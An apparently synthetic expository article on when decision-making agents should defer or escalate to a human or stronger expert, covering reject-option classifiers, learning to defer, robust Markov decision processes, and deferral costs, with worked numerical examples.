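# Deferral and escalation by agents under model uncertainty

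## What does it mean for an agent to defer, and when does it pay for a single decision?

Deferral is an agent's choice to hand a decision to someone else instead of acting on its own policy. The agent can be any system or person that makes a series of decisions, such as a scheduling program, a diagnostic classifier or a language model that runs software tools. The expert is whoever receives the decision, usually a person but sometimes a larger and more expensive model. Deferral is usually called escalation when the decision follows a set path to a person or system with more authority or ability. Deferral nearly always has a cost, c, because the expert charges a fee or loses time, or the work stops until the answer comes. This deferral cost is why an agent has to decide when to defer, since an agent with free access to a perfect expert could ask every time.

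*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an early working case, Electric Elves, a system that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each researcher had a software assistant, called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered meals. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would make a meeting on time. Friday could track the user's location but had to guess at their intentions. The user knew the answer but might not reply, and could not work with an assistant that checked every guess.

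Suppose Friday predicts that its user will be late to a meeting. It can push the meeting back or ask first. Moving the meeting unnecessarily disrupts the afternoon of everyone invited, while asking takes the user a minute. Whether to ask depends on how likely Friday is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, how much the question would inconvenience the user, and how likely the user is to know better.

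### Deferring, abstaining, asking and waiting

An unsure agent has options other than deferring, and the literature does not always distinguish them from deferral. When an agent abstains, nobody decides the case. In much of classification theory, the program may return "no answer" for a fixed penalty, and the analysis does not consider what happens next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that real cases usually still need a decision. A bail hearing or a medical scan needs an answer in the end, so a model that declines to give one in practice leaves the case to the judge or the doctor, with whatever strengths and weaknesses that person has.

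A clarifying question also involves another person, but the agent keeps control. A coding agent that asks which of two files the user meant, and then carries on, has not deferred. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, makes this distinction and gives a practical reason for it. If the request is ambiguous, the user can settle it with one reply. If the agent lacks a fact, looking it up or deferring is better, because the user may not know the fact either, and asking would then annoy them without helping.

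Postponing means that the same agent decides later. Friday could tell the other attendees that the meeting would start late, which inconvenienced them but gave it time to find out more. Scerri and colleagues let it chain such actions, for example by trying to decide, then delaying the meeting, then handing the decision to the user. Comparing waiting with asking now means considering a sequence of decisions, so the rest of this section assumes that the agent has to choose at once.

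The oldest work on the trade-off comes from pattern recognition. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may reject a case, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rejection rule and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Researchers on software agents began studying the problem in the 1990s as adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies its own autonomy and transfers control to others in key situations. They proposed different rules. As Scerri and colleagues recount, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel transferred control when doing so had the higher expected utility, Gunderson and Martin transferred it whenever uncertainty was high, and others did so when a mistake could cause serious harm. In machine learning, Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", in which the model's training accounts for the errors of the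 downstream decision-maker. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave a training objective for problems with many classes and proved that minimising it recovers the best pair of predictor and deferral rule. Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats Chow's problem as the special case with a single expert and a constant cost.

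### Chance and model uncertainty

Formal treatments usually place the agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) for those moves, and a distribution over starting states. The process is Markov because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

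A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history and can involve chance, but the simplest kind always gives the same action in the same state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value.

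In a small example from Grand-Clément, action 1 leads from a starting state to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives no reward, and both lead back to the start. Always taking action 1 has value γp/(1 − γ²) at the start, and always taking action 2 has value γ(1 − p)/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, these values are about 3.79 and 0.95, so action 1 is better. Action 1 still leads to the bad state one time in five, but this is chance within a known model, and the value already accounts for it.

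Now suppose the agent knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.8. At p = 0.3, action 1 is worth about 1.42 and action 2 about 3.32, so the better action depends on the unknown value of p. Model uncertainty means not knowing the true transition probabilities or rewards.

Many authors call chance "aleatoric" and model uncertainty "epistemic". *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) distinguishes the two by whether more observations reduce them, which holds only for epistemic uncertainty. Badings (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, argues that ordinary MDPs capture chance well enough but do not deal robustly with uncertainty about the model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the remedy of replacing the single set of transition probabilities with a set of candidates, called the ambiguity set.

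The same division applies to classifiers. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases in a region where the labels overlap, from novelty rejection, for cases with little or nothing like them in the training data. In practice the distinction can be unclear. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets a noisy reply from an unreliable tool. The noise is due to chance at that moment, but the agent can often reduce it by sending the query again.

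### The threshold with an infallible expert

A single decision is a very small MDP, with one starting state and two actions, act or defer. Let p now be the probability that the agent's best option is right. A wrong final decision incurs a loss of L, and a right one incurs none. Deferring incurs a loss of c, and we assume for now that the expert never errs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study this set-up for language-model agents in *Act or Escalate?*, with the added condition that L > c. Otherwise, the agent would never have a reason to defer.

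If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it defers, it pays c for certain. Deferral is cheaper when (1 − p)L > c, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c/L.

If L = 10 and c = 1, a mistake is as bad as ten deferrals, and the deferral threshold is 0.90. An agent that is right with probability 0.85 has an expected loss of 1.5 if it acts and 1 if it defers, so it should defer. At 0.95, the expected loss from acting is only 0.5, so it should act. At exactly 0.90, both options have an expected loss of 1.

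The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. An error four times as costly as a deferral puts it at 0.75, and one fifty times as costly puts it at 0.98. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well. When the correct threshold is 0.90, an agent that uses 0.80 will act at p = 0.85 and lose half a unit more on average than if it had deferred, while an agent that uses 0.95 will sometimes ask for help it does not need. The proof assumes that the agent's estimate of p is correct. An agent whose estimates are too high in effect applies a lower threshold than it intends, and how far real systems err in this way is an empirical question.

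Chow's rule is the same inequality with the loss from an error set to 1, so the classifier answers only if the most probable label has a probability of at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two labels. The classifier answers "positive" when the probability of a positive exceeds 1 − c, answers "negative" when it falls below c, and rejects in the band between. At c = 0.2 the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. It narrows as c rises and disappears at c = 0.5, because the more probable of two labels always has a probability of at least one half. In the running example, an agent with only two options should therefore never defer when the loss from deferring is 5 or more, however uncertain it is.

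### Comparing the agent with the expert

Experts make mistakes too. Let q be the probability that the expert is right. Deferring now costs c plus the expected loss from the expert's own errors, (1 − q)L. The agent should defer when

(1 − p)L > c + (1 − q)L, that is, when p < q − c/L.

If q = 0.95 and the other values stay the same, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85. An agent that is right with probability 0.87 has an expected loss of 1.3 if it acts. It should ask an expert who is never wrong, because the expected loss from asking is then 1. If the expert is right with probability 0.95, the expected loss from asking rises to 1.5, so the agent should act on its own.

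The derivation assumes that a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it, that the agent incurs c whether or not the expert is right, and that the loss is immediate. If a mistake takes effect only k steps later, its discounted loss is γᵏL, and the threshold becomes q − c/(γᵏL). With γ = 0.95 and a delay of ten steps, the threshold falls to about 0.78. An agent that discounts the future heavily will ask less often simply because its errors take effect later.

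Mozannar and Sontag prove the corresponding result for classifiers when asking carries no penalty: the agent should defer exactly when its best label is no more likely to be right than the expert's answer. They note that the analysis extends easily to a penalty that varies from case to case.

So far, q has had almost the same effect as a higher price. An expert who is right 95% of the time on every case is equivalent to an infallible one who charges 1.5 instead of 1, and 1 − 1.5/10 is again 0.85. Madras and colleagues prove more generally that when the expert's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer and learning to reject are the same problem with a shifted constant. The two problems differ once the expert does better on some cases than on others, as experts normally do.

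Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and passes uncertain cases to a doctor who can run further tests. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, and its confidence on them is low, so Chow's rule would have it pass them on. But if the doctor does even worse on these cases, the model should answer despite its low confidence, because deferring would incur a penalty and produce a less reliable decision. For an illness the doctor knows well, the model should defer even when its confidence is fairly high. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, using L = 10 and c = 1 throughout.

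| Case | Agent right (p) | Expert right (q) | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of deferring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 0.60 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 5.5 | act |
| Hard for the agent only | 0.60 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 1.2 | defer |
| Easy for both | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.5 | act |
| Fairly easy for the agent, routine for the expert | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 1.1 | defer |

An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.85 would get the first and last rows wrong. The two rows with p = 0.60 require opposite choices, although the agent is equally unsure in both. Some early adjustable-autonomy systems handed over control whenever uncertainty was high, which is a problem because the agent's uncertainty is only half of the comparison.

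Whether deferral helps also depends on the source of the uncertainty. If Friday's user is on a train that may or may not stop at a red signal, the user cannot predict the arrival much better than Friday can, so asking does not help. Deferral is useful when the expert knows something the agent does not. Model uncertainty may therefore be a reason to defer if the expert knows the model better, but chance that both face equally is not. Mozannar and Sontag model this difference in knowledge by letting the expert see information that the agent cannot. The agent then has to estimate q from the information it does have, as the share of similar-looking cases in which the expert is right.

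The comparison also matters for training. A natural procedure is to train the agent to be as accurate as possible, estimate its confidence and the expert's separately, and defer when the expert's is higher. This is sound in principle if the agent can represent any function, but it can fail when the agent's capacity is limited and accuracy on one group comes at the expense of another. Mozannar and Sontag construct such a case. The data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the agent can only draw a straight line between classes. An agent trained on all the data compromises between the groups and will probably separate the classes in neither. If training takes the expert into account, the agent instead ignores the larger group, fits the smaller one well and defers on the rest.

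In practice, q is hard to obtain because it must be known case by case, which requires records of both the expert's decisions and the correct answers. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data in their experiments because real records of this kind were difficult to obtain and evaluate. They suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that human errors follow common patterns. Where no such records exist, a fixed threshold may be the best option, and it works reasonably well if the expert's accuracy does not vary much across the cases the agent finds hard.

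### When the agent knows only a range for its own accuracy

The rule so far needs a single number for p, but an agent with a short track record can only estimate p within a range. Suppose Friday has predicted lateness in 50 similar situations and been right in 44. Its success rate is 0.88, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 0.94. Based on the success rate alone, Friday should act, because 0.88 is above the threshold of 0.85 for an expert with q = 0.95. But across the interval, the expected cost of acting ranges from 0.6 to 2.4, while deferring costs 1.5.

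A worst-case agent judges each option by the highest expected cost that its knowledge allows. Write p_low for the lower end of the interval. The worst case for acting is (1 − p_low)L. Deferring costs c + (1 − q)L whatever the agent's own accuracy may be, because the agent's accuracy plays no part once the expert decides. The agent therefore defers when

p_low < q − c/L,

which is the earlier threshold, unchanged, applied to the lower end of the interval. With an infallible expert the condition is p_low < 1 − c/L. Friday, with a lower end of 0.76, should ask. If it keeps the same success rate over a thousand cases, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.86 to 0.90, and it should act. Its accuracy has not changed in the meantime, only its knowledge of that accuracy. (The calculation lets the agent know q and c exactly. If it were also unsure about the expert, deferring would have a worst case of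 its own.)

Knowing a probability only to within an interval often does no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. At c = 0.2, for example, the classifier answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent should therefore act if its whole interval lies above the threshold and defer if the whole interval lies below it, whatever its attitude to risk. Caution changes the decision only when the interval straddles the threshold.

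There is some evidence that an agent should take extra care when its candidate models disagree. Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, study classifiers that use a set of priors instead of a single one. When the most probable class depends on the prior, the classifier returns several classes. Conventional classifiers, which must pick one, typically have low accuracy on these cases. This supports caution when the models give different answers, but it is weaker support for relying on the lower end of their estimates in particular.

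Deciding by the lower end of the accuracy range ignores how much higher the accuracy could be. An agent that knows its accuracy lies between 0.84 and 0.86 and one that knows only that it lies between 0.84 and 0.99 are both told to defer, at a cost of 1.5. The choice matters little for the first agent, since acting would cost between 1.4 and 1.6. For the second, acting could cost anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6, so deferring saves at most 0.1 and could add as much as 1.4.

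## How does deferral enter a robust Markov decision process?

Friday's range for its own accuracy, 0.76 to 0.94, was a set of possible models for a single decision. A longer task needs such a range for every step, and the loss from a mistake then depends on the reward the agent could still have earned. A robust MDP, which replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an ambiguity set, handles both.

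Suppose an agent has a task with a reward of 10 for success and −40 for failure, and failure ends the task. The agent estimates its failure chance at 0.05, but it has few records, and the true chance could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.20. If the failure chance is f, the expected reward from acting is 10(1 − f) − 40f, or 10 − 50f. That is 7.5 at the estimate, 9 at the lower end of the range and 0 at the upper end. The loss from a wrong decision, L, is the difference between the two rewards, 50.

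### The ambiguity set and the worst case

Let 𝒫 stand for the ambiguity set, P for one model in it, and R(π, P) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when P is the true model. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over P ∈ 𝒫 of R(π, P).

The inner minimum is the robust value of π, its value under the worst model in the set. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, call an agent that maximizes this value risk neutral but ambiguity averse. Such an agent averages over chance and takes the worst case only over models. In the example, the robust value of acting is 0, the average payoff at a failure chance of 0.20, even though the worst possible outcome is −40.

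Papers often describe the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent called nature then picks, from a set of possible models, the one that is worst for that policy. The opponent is a device for calculating a guarantee, so the environment need not be hostile. Grand-Clément shows that if the method for building the set from data captures the true model at least 95% of the time, the robust policy earns its robust value or more at least 95% of the time. An agent that draws the set too narrowly loses this guarantee.

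Suilen and colleagues describe three common kinds of set. An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound, as in the example. An L1-MDP limits the sum of the absolute changes to the estimated distribution's entries. A limit of 0.30 around the estimate of 0.05 would also allow a failure chance of 0.20, because moving 0.15 from success to failure changes two entries by 0.15 each. A multi-environment MDP lists a few complete models.

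### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Planners usually solve an ordinary MDP backwards, working out the values of later states and using them to choose earlier actions. With an ambiguity set, this works only if the worst model can be chosen separately for each state, a condition known as rectangularity.

A set is rectangular by state-action pair, or (s, a)-rectangular, when each pair has its own set 𝒫(s, a) and nature can combine any member of one with any member of another. It is rectangular by state, or s-rectangular, when each state has its own set, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one action is always twice as likely as another to lead to a certain state. Nature cannot choose the two probabilities separately, so the set is rectangular only by state. If a probability in some other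 state must also equal one of these two, the set is not rectangular at all.

For an (s, a)-rectangular set, the robust value V of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over P(s, a) ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s, a, s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The only difference from the ordinary equation is the minimum.

The equation is valid because nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. Whatever transition probabilities it picks for the current step, it can still pick the worst ones for every later step, so V(s′) is the right value to use for the next state. Grand-Clément makes the argument exact by fixing the agent's policy. Nature then faces an ordinary MDP with the same states, where its actions in each state are the transition probabilities that the set allows there, and its reward is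 the negative of the agent's. Rectangularity lets nature choose independently in each state, as an agent can in any MDP.

The planner starts from a guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. When the transition probabilities are given as intervals, the planner can find the inner minimum by sorting the next states by value. It first gives every state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability starting with the worst state, raising each state to its upper bound until none remains. Suppose an action leads to failure with probability between 0.02 and 0.20, to a delay with probability between 0.05 and 0.30, and to success with probability between 0.40 and 0.93. The lower bounds add up to 0.47, which leaves 0.53. Failure gets 0.18 of this, the delay gets 0.25 and success gets the last 0.10, so the worst-case probabilities are 0.20,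 0.30 and 0.50.

If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. It also doesn't matter whether nature must keep the same probabilities at every visit to a state or may change them, a result that Suilen and colleagues credit to Iyengar.

Sets that are rectangular only by state are more general and also allow backward planning, but the best policy may have to choose actions at random, because the worst case must be a single model for all the actions in a state. Ho and colleagues present algorithms for several common sets of this kind that often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP.

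### Why general sets are intractable

When states share an unknown, the best action in one state can depend on how that unknown affects another. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent is equally likely to start in state A or state B, and payoffs in both depend on the same unknown number p between 0 and 1. In A, its best action is worth 1 − p. In B, it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble worth 2p − 1.

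If B is considered alone, the robust choice is the certain 0, because the gamble loses 1 if p = 0. But if p = 0, the agent also gets 1 whenever it starts in A. The gamble is therefore a hedge, since it loses only when A's reward is high. An agent that accepts the gamble half the time averages 0.25 over the two starting states, whatever p is. One that always refuses it is guaranteed only 0, because A yields nothing if p = 1. A planner that solves each state separately will refuse the gamble and miss the better policy.

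With general sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on the classic puzzle of whether a tour of a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Each point is a state, and the agent earns 1 whenever it is at the starting point. Nature chooses the moves along the network, but the probabilities of entering each state must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of leaving it. The worst case keeps the agent away from the start for as long as possible, and a full tour, if there is one, does this best. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists. The rule about entering states makes the problem hard because it links nature's choices across the whole network.

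Ho and colleagues report a recent proof that the two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow backward planning, unless one restricts the rewards. Most applications therefore assume one of them, even where the unknowns are probably linked.

### Adding a deferral action

Several published models have some of the parts needed here. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014), control switches between a human operator and an automatic controller, and the operator's effort carries a penalty, but the transition probabilities are known. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh let a robust agent fall back on an existing policy in any state, without a penalty.

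The closest model is in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021), which adds a deferral action to an MDP. When the agent defers, the clinician's policy decides for one time step, and the agent subtracts a penalty c from the value. The agent compares deferring now with acting now, allowing in both cases for deferrals it may make later. To handle model uncertainty, it draws many models from a probability distribution fitted to past data and calculates the share in which deferring has the higher value. It defers when this share exceeds a safety threshold τ.

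No published model appears to combine a deferral fee with a worst case over models, so the rule below is derived from the standard robust Bellman equation. It assumes an (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty set.

Add an action called "defer" to every state where the expert is available. It needs its own transition probabilities P(s, defer, s′), which describe what happens when the expert decides in state s, and its own set 𝒫(s, defer) for whatever the agent does not know about them. With a one-step handover, in which the expert makes one decision and control returns to the agent, deferring is worth

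−c + min over P(s, defer) ∈ 𝒫(s, defer) of Σ P(s, defer, s′)[r(s, defer, s′) + γV(s′)].

V(s′) is the agent's own robust value at the next state, where it can act or defer again and pay again. (The fee is fixed here, though delays and queues can make it vary.)

With a lasting transfer, the expert keeps control to the end. Let V_E(s) be the robust value of the expert's policy from s onward, before subtracting the fee c. The transfer is worth V_E(s) − c. The planner represents this in the MDP by adding a second copy of every state, in which the expert is in charge and the agent has no actions.

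The agent should defer in any state where the best deferral option has a higher worst-case value than the agent's own best action. This is the robust version of the earlier rule for known probabilities, which compared expected costs.

If the fee is the same, the two forms of deferral differ only in what follows the expert's first decision. After a one-step handover the agent continues with value V(s′), whereas after a lasting transfer the expert continues with value V_E(s′) at no further charge. A lasting transfer is therefore better if the expert is worth more from the next state on than an agent that would have to pay again to defer, and a one-step handover is better if the agent can do the rest well by itself.

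### A single decision

Suppose the expert fails with probability 0.02 and deferring reduces the reward by c = 3. Deferring is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 − 3 = 6. An agent that trusts its estimate of 0.05 for its own failure probability acts, because it values acting at 7.5. A robust agent defers, because acting could be worth as little as 0.

The earlier rule for a single decision, p_low < q − c/L, gives the same answer. The agent's lowest possible chance of success is 0.80, which is below the threshold of 0.98 − 3/50 = 0.92, so it defers. Equivalently, the robust agent defers when the upper end of its range for the chance of failure is above 0.08. At exactly 0.08, acting and deferring have the same worst-case value, 6. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a tie-break that also considers the other models in the set and rules out any policy that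 another one dominates. Under this tie-break the agent should act, because acting is worth 6 at worst but 9 if the failure chance is 0.02, while deferring is worth 6 in every model.

Joshi and colleagues' rule can give a different answer because it depends on how probable each model is. Suppose that, given the data, there is a 30% probability that the failure chance is above 0.08, where deferring is better. Their agent defers if τ is 0.2 and acts if τ is 0.5. It would make the same choice whether the failure chances above 0.08 were 0.09 or 0.20, because the rule uses the probability that deferring is better and ignores how much better it is. The robust agent instead considers how bad the worst model is and ignores how improbable that model may be.

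An expert can also help without taking over the decision, by ruling out some of the models. For one-off decisions, *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) measures how much the guarantee can improve when an expert doubts that a very good result is attainable and the agent drops the models that would allow one. Other kinds of knowledge can rule out models too. If an expert could show that the agent's failure chance was at most 0.06, acting would be worth at least 7, which is 1 more than deferring is worth after its fee. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to 1 for this information.

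### Two stages

Now suppose the task has two stages and gives the reward of 10 only if both succeed. Failure at either stage still gives a reward of −40 and ends the task, and there is no discounting. The expert charges 3 for each decision.

The second stage is identical to the single decision, so the robust agent defers there and the stage is worth 6. If the agent acts at the first stage, the worst case is 0.80 × 6 − 0.20 × 40, or −3.2. If it defers, the value is −3 + 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 40, or 2.08. The robust agent therefore defers at both stages. An agent that trusts its estimate values the second stage at 7.5 and the whole task at 0.95 × 7.5 − 0.05 × 40, or 5.125, so it acts at both stages.

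If the expert takes over the whole task for a single fee of 3, both stages succeed with probability 0.9604, and the transfer is worth 5.02. The table gives the value of each plan both if the agent's estimate is correct and in the worst case.

| Plan | Value if the failure chance is 0.05 | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Act twice | 5.125 | −8 |
| Act, then defer | 3.70 | −3.20 |
| Defer, then act | 3.55 | −3.80 |
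| Defer twice, with two fees | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Lasting transfer, with one fee | 5.02 | 5.02 |

When the agent can ask for only one decision at a time and its estimate is right, deferring twice yields about 3 less than acting twice. A lasting transfer yields only about 0.1 less and avoids a possible outcome of −8. An agent that trusts its estimate would still decline the transfer to gain that 0.1.

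The form of deferral also changes how much uncertainty justifies it. With one-step handovers, the agent should defer at the second stage when the upper end of its range is above 0.08, but at the first stage only when it is above about 0.085. The first-stage threshold is higher because an early failure loses less. It forfeits a stage worth 6 rather than a payment of 10, so the total loss is 46 rather than 50. A lasting transfer from the start is worthwhile when the upper end exceeds about 0.051, because one fee covers both stages.

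This gap grows with the length of the task. With three stages, asking each time has a robust value of −1.76, so the agent would do better not to start, while a lasting transfer is still worth 4.06. But a lasting transfer gives up whatever the agent does better. If the agent were known to have a 0.01 chance of failing at the second of two stages, it could defer once and finish the task alone, which is worth 5.51.

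### When the stages are linked

The −8 for acting twice is calculated with a failure chance of 0.20 at both stages. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, object that rectangular sets allow the worst case to occur in every state at once, which can make policies too cautious when the unknowns have common causes.

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) limit the number of states whose probabilities can depart from the estimate. This can reverse the decision to defer. Suppose the upper end of the range is 0.10 instead of 0.20. With a rectangular set, acting twice guarantees 0.50 and deferring twice guarantees 2.08, so an agent limited to one-step handovers defers. If only one of the two stages can depart from 0.05, acting twice guarantees 0.95 × 0.90 × 50 − 40 = 2.75, and the agent should do the whole task itself.

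Mannor and colleagues justify the limit by showing that when departures are independent and individually unlikely, there will probably be few of them. The argument fails for an agent whose errors have a single cause. If both stages rely on the same outdated map and it is wrong, the agent will probably do badly at both. The worst case for acting twice is then the same as with the rectangular set, and the agent should defer.

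The limit also makes the problem harder to solve, and NP-hard if nature must choose the affected states in advance. Backward planning works again if nature can choose as the task unfolds and the agent sees each departure after it happens, as a helicopter pilot would notice a storm. The state only has to include the number of departures still allowed.

Goyal and Grand-Clement link states differently, by treating every transition distribution as a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that states can share. If each unknown distribution can vary independently of the others, the best robust policy is deterministic and quick to compute. In their experiments, this policy did better than the one from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated probabilities.

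### What the expert has to add

Suppose the expert sees the same state as the agent, can take only the actions open to the agent, and differs only in knowing the true transition probabilities. If the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, an agent that considers only the worst case should not give up any reward for this knowledge, even though it is unsure of its model.

The reason is min-max duality. An expert who knows P earns the maximum of R(π, P) over all policies, so the agent is guaranteed the smallest of these maxima over 𝒫. Goyal and Grand-Clement note that for s-rectangular sets this minimum equals the agent's best robust value. Deferring to such an expert therefore guarantees the agent what it could already secure alone, minus c.

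The worst-case criterion can give no value to an expert's knowledge of the true model. For example, one action might succeed with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, where p could be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who knows p picks the better action, but in the worst case, p = 0.5, the expert succeeds only half the time. An agent that tosses a coin also succeeds half the time, whatever p is, so its worst case is no worse than the expert's. An agent that averaged over the models would give up some reward for the expert's knowledge, because it helps at every other value of p.

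If the expert knew the agent's true failure chance but took the same action, the task would fail just as often. The expert's failure chance of 0.02 in the running example must therefore come from some other advantage, such as skill, better tools or facts about the case that the agent cannot see. Anyone who sets up the deferral action should base its probabilities on what happens when the expert decides, not on the agent's own model with the uncertainty removed.

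When the same cause of failure affects both the agent and the expert, acting and deferring should be compared under the same model. Suppose the agent fails with probability 0.05 and the expert with 0.02 if a case is ordinary, but with 0.20 and 0.16 if it is unusual. Acting is worth 7.5 in an ordinary case and 0 in an unusual one, while deferring is worth 6 and −1, so acting is better in both. But an agent that acted only when the worst case for acting was at least as good as the best case for deferring would compare 0 with 6 and defer.

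Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, criticise a standard test that accepts a new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the best case of the policy already in use. Even the existing policy can fail this test. They instead look for the policy with the largest improvement that holds in every model, with both policies facing the same model each time. The max-min rule compares worst case with worst case, so it is less prone than the standard test to rejecting a policy that is at least as good in every model. It never prefers deferral when acting is better in every model. Here the worst case is 0 for acting and −1 for deferring, so the rule selects acting.

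Petrik and colleagues' problem is NP-hard in general, even with a rectangular uncertainty set. It becomes an ordinary robust MDP when the transition probabilities under the existing policy are known. They argue that these probabilities are often nearly known, because past data usually come from running that policy. The same holds for many uses of deferral. In Joshi and colleagues' setting, for example, the records come from clinicians' own decisions, so the agent has far more data on what happens when it defers than when it acts.

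Whichever comparison the agent uses, it should apply it separately in each state. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) describes a problem with two separate parts, one modeled precisely and the other imprecisely. The sensible policy is to use the new rule in the first part and the old one in the second. A method that accepts or rejects the new rule as a whole keeps the old one everywhere, because the imprecise part lowers the new rule's total. An agent that could only defer always or never would make the same mistake.

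### Randomised deferral

An agent can sometimes secure more by choosing at random between acting and deferring, if the two go wrong in different models. Suppose an office may or may not have changed its rules. The agent has learned the new rules, and the expert knows the old ones. Acting yields 10 if the rules have changed and 0 if they have not. Deferring yields the reverse, after the fee. Either choice alone secures 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose, it secures 5, because its expected payoff is 5 in both cases.

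Randomising works here because nature must choose one model for the whole state before the agent draws its action. This requires a set of models that is rectangular by state but not by state-action pair. If nature could respond to the draw, it would pick the old rules whenever the agent acted and the new ones whenever it deferred, and randomising would not help. Suilen and colleagues give a two-action example in which the agent can guarantee itself 75 if nature does not see the action, but only 55 if it does. In the office, the rules do not depend on the coin toss, so it is reasonable to assume that nature does not see the action.

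The same effect appears in Petrik and colleagues' comparison with an existing policy. In their example with two models, one change improves on that policy by 1 in the first model and by 0 in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees an improvement, but an even mix of the two guarantees an improvement of 1/2.

Randomising between acting and deferring does not help in the running example. Deferring is worth 6 in every model, so acting some of the time would only lower the worst case. A mix can help only if deferring does badly in some model where acting does well.

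Even then, randomising has practical drawbacks. The 5 is an average, and on any one day the agent still gets 10 or 0. Grand-Clément points out that randomised decisions can be hard to explain to practitioners in a field such as healthcare. A hospital, for example, might reasonably refuse to choose at random which patients see a doctor.

If the same unknown governs a long series of decisions, the agent may need to randomise only once. Grand-Clément shows this with the earlier example of two actions whose probabilities are swapped, but with p fixed at either 0 or 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin for every decision secures about 2.37. It secures about 4.29 if it tosses the coin only for the first decision, learns from the outcome which action is right, and uses that action from then on.

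## What does deferral cost, and how do delays, queues and budgets change the rule?

In the two-stage task, the expert charged a fixed fee of 3 per decision, which the robust Bellman equation subtracted. A fixed fee doesn't describe most real deferrals well, because a person spends longer on a hard case than on an easy one, work may stop until the answer arrives, and a case sent to a busy expert delays the cases behind it. The examples below return to the single decision with L = 10, except where they use a published model's figures.

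### Fees and labour

When several experts are available, each can have its own fee and error rate. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a cost that adds a fixed charge to a weight that applies if the expert is wrong. Its expected value is the earlier cost of deferring to a fallible expert, (1 − q)L + c. Suppose a mistake costs 10, a general reviewer is right 90% of the time and charges 0.5, and a specialist is right 99% of the time and charges 1.2. Their expected costs are 1.5 and 1.3, so the specialist is better. If a mistake cost only 5, the expected costs would be 1.0 and 1.25, and the general reviewer would be better. The agent should find the expert with the lowest expected cost and then compare that cost with the expected cost of acting.

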